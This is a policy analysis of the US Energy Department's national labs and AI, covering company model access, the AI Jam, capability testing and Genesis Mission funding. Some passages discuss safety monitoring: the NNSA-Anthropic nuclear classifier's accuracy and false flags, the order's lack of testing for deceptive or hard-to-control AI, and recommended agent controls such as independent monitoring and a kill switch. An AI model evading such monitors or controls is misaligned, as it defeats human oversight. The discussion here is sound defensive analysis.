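OpenAI announced its agreement with the national labs on 30 January 2025. The company said about 15,000 scientists could use its reasoning models, and it planned to work with Microsoft to install one on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three NNSA labs, were to share it. Los Alamos planned to move Venado to a classified network, and OpenAI said its staff with security clearances would advise on nuclear security uses.

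Stevens was right that DOE needed a powerful model inside a secure facility, but the Venado arrangement provided one without DOE having to train it. The arrangement did less to address his point about trust, because the labs still depended on OpenAI for the model's design and for any knowledge of its training data. The 15,000 figure refers to access, and neither side appears to have published a measurement of what the model contributed to research on Venado.

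Nine labs hosted the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam four weeks later, on 28 February 2025. The Hill's *Energy Department scientists participate in ‘AI Jam’ with OpenAI, Anthropic* described it as part of the same collaboration. Volunteers tried problems from their own fields on OpenAI's o1-pro, o3-mini-high and deep research tools and on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then recorded and assessed the answers. Thakur noted that OpenAI staff were in the rooms.

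Accounts of the event's size differ. OpenAI's *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"* reports 1,500 scientists, over 4,000 research questions and over 20,000 prompts. Thakur counted over 2,800 problems and over 15,000 assessed responses. The gap may be partly because not every prompt was assessed.

The terms were generous to the companies, which got thousands of expert problems and judgements. The rules that Argonne National Laboratory (2025) set out allowed both the labs and the AI companies to train models on the final approved collection of data, but not to share it beyond present and future Jam participants. Both sides also had to review publications that drew on the data. Thakur listed helping the companies improve their models as one of the event's goals, reasoning that better models would improve the labs' research.

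Few results from that data are public. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2025) said a follow-up report would cover how scientists could use the models, but no table of accuracy by model or field appears to be public. The available evidence is mainly anecdotal. Thakur cited a Brookhaven physicist who credited o3-mini-high with helping to derive an equation for a previously unsolved problem, "despite quite a few errors" in its answers. In *It's Time to Jam* (Plata and Yazak), another Brookhaven researcher, Paul Baity, said that in his earlier experience ChatGPT was good at small coding tasks but sometimes made mistakes.

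Livermore later bought broad access to Claude. In July 2025 Anthropic announced that, after a pilot, the lab was making the model available to about 10,000 scientists and other staff, in a version approved for sensitive but unclassified government data. This figure is again the number of people who could use the model, and there is no published measure of how much faster or better they worked.

The labs' behaviour supports a narrower version of Stevens's claim. They found company models useful for general reasoning, coding and literature work, and no lab built a competing model. It is still unclear whether the government should build its own models for classified weapons data or large instrument datasets, because nobody has published a serious attempt at either.

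### Testing models for dangerous capabilities

The labs also examined company models for risks. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 gave DOE much of this work. The order required DOE to build testbeds and tools to judge whether AI could produce outputs that posed nuclear, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats, and to develop guardrails against them. Fu told Congress in December 2023 that DOE was also working with the Commerce Department on benchmarks and helping decide which models and computing clusters companies should have to report. NNSA was already analysing model outputs with industry.

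President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. This removed the legal basis for the reporting requirement and ended DOE's tasks under the order, but the labs kept their staff, computers and authority over nuclear security. The revocation did not cover an October 2024 national security memorandum that gave NNSA a leading role in classified testing for nuclear and radiological risks.

Some of the technical work also continued. Cappello and colleagues described ChemRisk, a test Argonne was developing with Livermore experts to measure models' potentially sensitive chemical knowledge. To avoid hazardous subjects, its multiple-choice and open-ended questions cover related properties that researchers can discuss openly.

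The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce connected this expertise to the rest of the government. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, set it up in November 2024 with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. Ten national labs took part. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and kept its role in testing for national security risks. The taskforce does not appear to have published any evaluations under its own name.

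### The biology study and the nuclear classifier

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of AI in biology labs in July 2024. In an earlier OpenAI study, 100 participants had answered written questions about biological threats, and access to GPT-4 gave them at most a mild advantage. Written answers cannot show whether someone could do the physical work, so the two planned to watch experts and novices carry out standard, harmless lab procedures with help from a model with vision and voice capabilities.

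In late 2025 Ethan Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos reported a pilot of this general kind. They recruited lab employees with no hands-on biology experience and gave them a routine exercise with harmless bacteria. One group had an AI reasoning model, and the control group had only the internet. The researchers recorded which stages people completed and how they used the help available. This is a much better design than a quiz, but a pilot can't give a reliable estimate of how much AI helps, and models have improved a lot since.

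NNSA and the labs had evaluated Anthropic's Claude in a Top Secret environment, according to Plushcap's summary of the company's statement on the AI Jam. NNSA and Anthropic then built a classifier, a program that sorts nuclear-related conversations into harmless and concerning ones. NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so NNSA supplied a list of warning signs and Anthropic tested the classifier on about 300 artificial prompts.

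Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96%. After Anthropic put it into use, however, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, and a second stage of review had to correct these errors. The test used about 300 artificial prompts, a small number for a system that has to find very rare conversations among millions.

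### Whether DOE can test its own suppliers

DOE's best qualification for this work is its access to secret intelligence, which Turk had stressed to the Senate. That access is close to decisive for nuclear weapons, where companies and ordinary outside auditors may be unable to recognise a dangerous answer. It matters less for biology and cybersecurity, where plenty of the expertise is in universities and private firms.

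The labs now depend on the companies whose models they test. They use the models daily, and the AI Jam's rules gave the companies a role in reviewing what the labs published. The financial ties have grown since then. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms were putting $2.4 billion of tools and computing credits into a DOE-led consortium. No public evidence suggests that a lab has softened a finding, but most findings are not public.

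The conflict of interest is probably least serious at NNSA, whose mission suffers if a chatbot helps someone build a nuclear weapon. It matters more when a lab reports on how useful or reliable a supplier's model is, since a favourable report also justifies the lab's purchase. DOE could reduce the problem by letting the Commerce Department's centre publish unclassified results without company approval, and by keeping the staff who test models separate from those who negotiate access.

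## The Genesis Mission and what the labs received

President Trump's administration dropped the FASST name in 2025 but kept much of the labs' argument. By April 2025 the new Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, was calling the AI race the next Manhattan Project, a comparison that Stevens had made to the Senate in 2023. When the president created the Genesis Mission that November, Wright compared it with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, according to the American Institute of Physics. The Manhattan Project comparison fits the labs' history, but that project had enormous funding and one product, while Genesis started with no money of its own and instructions to find at least 20 problems to work on.

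### The 2025 budget law and the executive order

Congress had already provided some money through the budget law that Trump signed in July 2025. The law gave DOE $150 million to start work on self-improving AI models for science, mainly by cleaning and preparing scientific data, a task that Stevens had warned could delay everything else. It gave NNSA another $115 million to speed up its missions with AI (Zhang 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). The total was far below the $2.4 billion a year in the original FASST bill, but Congress had actually appropriated it.

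The order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), makes the Energy Secretary responsible for the mission within DOE and gives the president's science adviser general leadership across the government. DOE must build and run an "American Science and Security Platform", meant to combine supercomputers, secure cloud computing, scientific datasets, foundation models for particular fields, robotic laboratories, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It must also set rules for its partners on intellectual property, data access, cybersecurity and user vetting. These duties fall on the Secretary, so the labs' obligations come through DOE, and the order does not mention the directors' council.

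| Deadline | What DOE had to do | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Send the White House at least 20 national challenges | DOE published 26 on 12 February; submission date unclear |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify available computing, storage and networks | Unclear |
| 24 March 2026 | Identify initial data and models, and plan how to add more datasets | Unclear |
| 22 July 2026 | Review the labs' capacity for AI-directed experiments | Unclear |
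| 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | DOE showed a recorded demonstration on 22 July |
| 24 November 2026 | Send the president a first annual report | Unclear |

The order does not require DOE to publish any of these documents, so the unclear entries are not evidence of missed deadlines.

DOE began work on the challenges before the Genesis Mission existed. Slides from a training course, Argonne National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission* (2026), trace the list to 134 "AI Lighthouse" proposals from DOE offices in late 2024, when Biden was president and DOE was still promoting FASST. Reviewers reduced these to 26 areas, and Zhang (2026) reported the publication of a list of 26 in February. By July other agencies had joined and the list had grown to 33, according to FedScoop. The list's origin is good evidence that much of Genesis is renamed work from the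 FASST period.

The evidence on the platform is weaker. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) describes a video that DOE played at a summit in Washington after several delays. In it, users signed in once, picked a company's model through a "Model Access Gateway", and connected it to lab datasets and simulation tools. Oak Ridge had worked on the single sign-on, which was as much an administrative problem as a technical one, and Jefferson Lab staff had built other components. A video can't show whether outside scientists can use the system for real work. The research teams that DOE selected the same day will be a better test of that.

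### Where the money came from

DOE announced its first Genesis awards in December 2025, with most of the $320 million going to the national labs. Four labs shared $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will host AI models and data for other researchers. Argonne received $30 million for the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which is supposed to build self-improving models for several scientific fields. That budget is small compared with Stevens's plan for about ten frontier models a year. Much of the remaining money paid for AI research in areas such as particle physics, materials and nuclear science.

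Not all of this was new. DOE said the money came from the 2025 law and "other DOE appropriations", according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). Zhang noted that DOE had opened some of the competitions in 2024, a year before the mission existed.

In March 2026 DOE invited research teams to apply for another $293 million. Under Secretary Darío Gil said the department received more than 5,000 proposals, a record, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*. In July DOE announced 278 winning teams in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Universities led 168 of the teams, national labs led 87, or a little under a third, companies led 19 and nonprofits led 4. Of the 17 labs, 16 took part in at least one project. The largest project was a three-year, $60 million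 effort on nuclear energy. DOE warned that selection only opened negotiations and did not guarantee funding.

Most of these were small Phase I projects. In October, DOE added six more Phase I projects and 12 larger Phase II projects worth $159 million, or about $13 million each, bringing the first-year total to 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). FedScoop had reported in July that DOE had allocated $250 million of the $293 million. Adding the October awards gives $409 million, so either the two figures overlap or DOE is counting money beyond the original call. Phase I teams can apply for Phase II until 17 December 2026, according to NJIT's *The Genesis Mission*.

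*Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, published by the Washington think tank IFP, concludes that most of the money in both rounds came from DOE's regular budget, including money for work the Office of Science was already funding, or from the labs' own research funds. The only clearly new appropriation is the $265 million in the 2025 law, and some of that may not have gone to Genesis awards.

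The most quoted figure for the mission is much larger. In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) counted "Federal commitments" from more than 15 agencies, which were contributing datasets and research facilities as well as grants. It did not divide the total by agency, but some agencies gave their own figures:

- The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027, according to AIP.
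- The National Science Foundation committed $380 million for 20 automated laboratory sites with the Astera Institute, more than $80 million for data infrastructure and up to $100 million for datasets, according to GovConWire.

These add up to about $2.1 billion, more than half of it for a year that Congress had not yet funded. Most of the $5 billion belongs to other agencies, which might have spent much of it on similar research anyway, so it is misleading to describe the total as new money for DOE or its labs.

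Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that companies' contributions have also grown, from over $800 million in July to $2.5 billion by November. Google's $40 million, for example, was in AI tokens and cloud credits. If companies value these at the prices they charge customers, providing them probably costs much less. The labs can use the credits to run experiments but not to pay scientists.

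### Supercomputers and land

DOE announced two sets of supercomputer agreements in October 2025. AMD would supply chips for Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge, in a partnership worth $1 billion. Nvidia and Oracle would work with Argonne on Equinox and Solstice. The labs planned to have Lux and Equinox running in 2026. Discovery is due for delivery in 2028 and should start operating in 2029.

DOE normally buys its supercomputers. Under the new model, a DOE official said, the department hosts the machines, the companies provide them and cover the capital spending, and both sides share the computing power (IEEE ComSoc, *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion AI supercomputer partnership with AMD*, 2025, reproducing a Reuters report). DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* also refers to "shared investments and shared computing power" at Argonne. NVIDIA said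 Solstice would include "industry investments and use cases".

The announcements did not specify who owns each machine or what share of its time goes to government science, the two terms that matter most to the labs. Nvidia rated Equinox and Solstice at a combined 2,200 AI exaflops, more than twice what Stevens had wanted DOE to have by 2030, although the two figures may assume different numerical precision. A lab with half of the machines' time could train very large models, but a tenth, divided among hundreds of projects, probably would not be enough.

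The companies may be paying for the hardware, but hosting it still leaves the Department of Energy (DOE) with large costs that Congress has not agreed to cover. In its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, DOE asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. The money would support Lux, Equinox and Solstice, upgrade lab infrastructure and fund some quantum computing work, as Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*. DOE planned to take it from funds that Congress had appropriated for hydrogen projects under Biden. Both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion, according to Wilkinson. The House committee's bill instead included $60 million for Equinox and Lux, according to AIP.

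DOE has also offered companies land. In April 2025 it named 16 of its sites as possible locations for AI data centres, and in July it chose four to develop first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Savannah River and a former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. Private developers would build and run the centres. A lab gets computing time from a neighbouring data centre only if the lease provides for it, so this offer did more for the administration's aim of building AI infrastructure quickly than for the labs' scientific case.

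### How Genesis differs from FASST

| | FASST | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Government frontier AI for science, energy and security | Double the productivity and impact of US research within a decade |
| Data | 1,000 trillion tokens over five years, in Stevens's sketch | Federal scientific datasets, with no token target in the order |
| Computing | 1,000 AI exaflops by 2030, in Stevens's sketch | Existing DOE machines, cloud services and new machines shared with companies |
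| Models | New general models for open science and national security, plus models for particular fields | Company models, field-specific models and AI agents |
| Partners | The labs, with help from industry | The labs, more than 15 agencies and about 70 organisations in a consortium |
| Legal basis | A bill that expired in January 2025 | An executive order |
| AI safety | Classification of AI risks, including loss of control, and alignment research, in the Senate bill | Cybersecurity, classification and vetting of users |

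The biggest change is that scientists will get their most capable general models from companies instead of from DOE. This is a reasonable choice given how far company models have advanced since 2023, and it avoids spending scarce lab money on building weaker models. The drawback is that companies will control prices and access.

The labs still train models where they have unusual data. Oak Ridge holds copies of the Department of Veterans Affairs' health records in a secure computing area. Researchers have used the lab's Frontier supercomputer to train models on 1.7 trillion tokens of clinical text, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, which sets out the 33 challenges. These models illustrate Stevens's argument better than AuroraGPT does, because most companies could not obtain those records. They also support the case for building specialised models rather than general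 ones.

Genesis covers much less of AI safety than the Senate's FASST bill. The order protects data and computers from outsiders but does not require anyone to test whether the mission's own AI systems are dangerous, deceptive or hard to control. This gap matters more as the projects become more ambitious. One new challenge, for example, uses AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of weapon components, including nuclear ones.

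Some staff are working on the problem at a lower level. The Argonne slides include recommendations from a Genesis working meeting that teams give an agent more autonomy only as evidence of its reliability grows. Coding help would need logs and a spending limit. An agent that operates physical equipment would need a fixed protocol, minimal access rights, independent monitoring and a kill switch. These controls are sensible, but as recommendations they do not replace binding rules.

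### The "Genesis tax"

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, told Wright at a House hearing in June 2026 that the mission imposed a "Genesis tax" on DOE's other research. Wright replied that it took nothing from the Office of Science's programmes because AI tools are useful in every field (Zhang, 2026, *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing*). That does not really answer Foster, because a biologist whose grant shrinks to pay for an AI platform has still lost the money, even if the platform later proves useful in biology.

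The administration's budget requests made the criticism plausible. Its 2027 request would have cut the Office of Science by 13%, to $7.14 billion, and biological and environmental research by 54%. Even the division that runs the open-science supercomputers would have lost 1%. The total for all the programmes under Gil still rose by $116 million, according to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), apparently because it included the $1.2 billion for the AI and quantum office. AI spending across DOE would have risen by 122% to $1.97 billion, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Winners and Losers in the President's FY2027 Dept of Energy Budget Request*.

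But Congress has mostly refused to make these cuts. The administration asked for a 14% cut to the Office of Science in 2026, but Congress gave the office $8.25 billion. For 2027, the House committee proposed a 1% increase. Where DOE only relabelled projects as part of Genesis, no one lost funding either. The dispute is therefore about whether DOE has moved money between programmes within the budgets Congress approved.

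In November 2026 Gil "pushed back" on reports that his office was diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). He also told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and that Congress should invest more. Both sides could be right, since a mission short of money has a reason to draw on other budgets. DOE could settle much of the argument by publishing which budget line funded each Genesis award and what that line paid for the year before.

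The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would cap spending on Genesis work across three DOE offices at about $467.8 million. The cap is higher than either round of awards so far, but it would limit how much money those offices could redirect to the mission.

Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official under Biden, argued that Genesis should add to other agencies' research rather than replace it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Axios that the goal of scientific leadership was hard to reconcile with a four-decade decline in public research spending.

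DOE has also lost people who could judge the trade-offs. Wright acknowledged at the June hearing that the department may have fewer employees than 18 months earlier, but said their output had risen dramatically. In September 2025 DOE merged its six scientific advisory committees into one, including the computing committee that had heard Stevens's FASST plan. Foster complained that DOE now announced projects "without the independent set of eyes".

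### What doubling research productivity would mean

DOE added the goal of doubling research productivity within a decade, which is not in the executive order. DOE describes the goal as doubling the "productivity and impact" of science and engineering, while the White House has written of doubling the country's research output. The difference matters because a country can double its output by spending twice as much, without any gain in productivity.

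In December 2025 Gil told the House science committee that he would judge the mission by its AI computing capacity, the size and readiness of its datasets, the problem-solving ability of its models, and whether scientists adopted them. These criteria are useful for managing the programme, but none of them measures scientific productivity, so DOE could do well on all four without increasing the rate of discovery.

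Wright came closer to defining a measure in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, asked how DOE would measure the goal. Wright suggested the speed of drug discovery, or getting $2 trillion worth of research progress for $1 trillion. The drug measure is concrete, and one of the 33 challenges aims to halve the time it takes to bring a drug to patients within ten years. But clinical trials and regulatory review, which DOE does not control, take up much of that time. The dollar measure would require putting a dollar value on discoveries, and economists have no agreed method for that.

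The order requires DOE's annual reports to cover scientific advances, publications and prototypes. Publication counts will become less informative as AI makes papers easier to write. Working out what Genesis itself caused will be harder, because scientists everywhere are getting better AI tools from companies, so American research could become much more productive even if the mission achieved nothing.

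DOE received more than 5,000 proposals and chose 278 initial winners, so it must have rejected many teams that reviewers scored almost as highly as the winners. Independent reviewers could compare what the two groups achieve over five years, without knowing which teams had Genesis support. This test would measure the effect of the grants and platform together and would miss benefits that spread to other scientists, but it would be far more convincing than a count of exaflops.

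### Making the mission permanent

Gil calls Genesis a "decade-long endeavor", but a future president could end it by revoking the order, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. In June 2026 Gil told Axios that the mission needed a bipartisan law and more research funding, and that he was in talks with members of both chambers. He made the case again in November, telling Wilkinson that the mission could not reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own".

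Congress could also use a law to restore parts of the FASST bill that the order lacks, such as the work on loss-of-control risks, and to define what DOE has to double. The budget is more urgent. DOE and the labs are operating on a temporary extension of 2026 funding that expires on 11 December 2026, and as of late November Congress had not agreed on the mission's funding for 2027.
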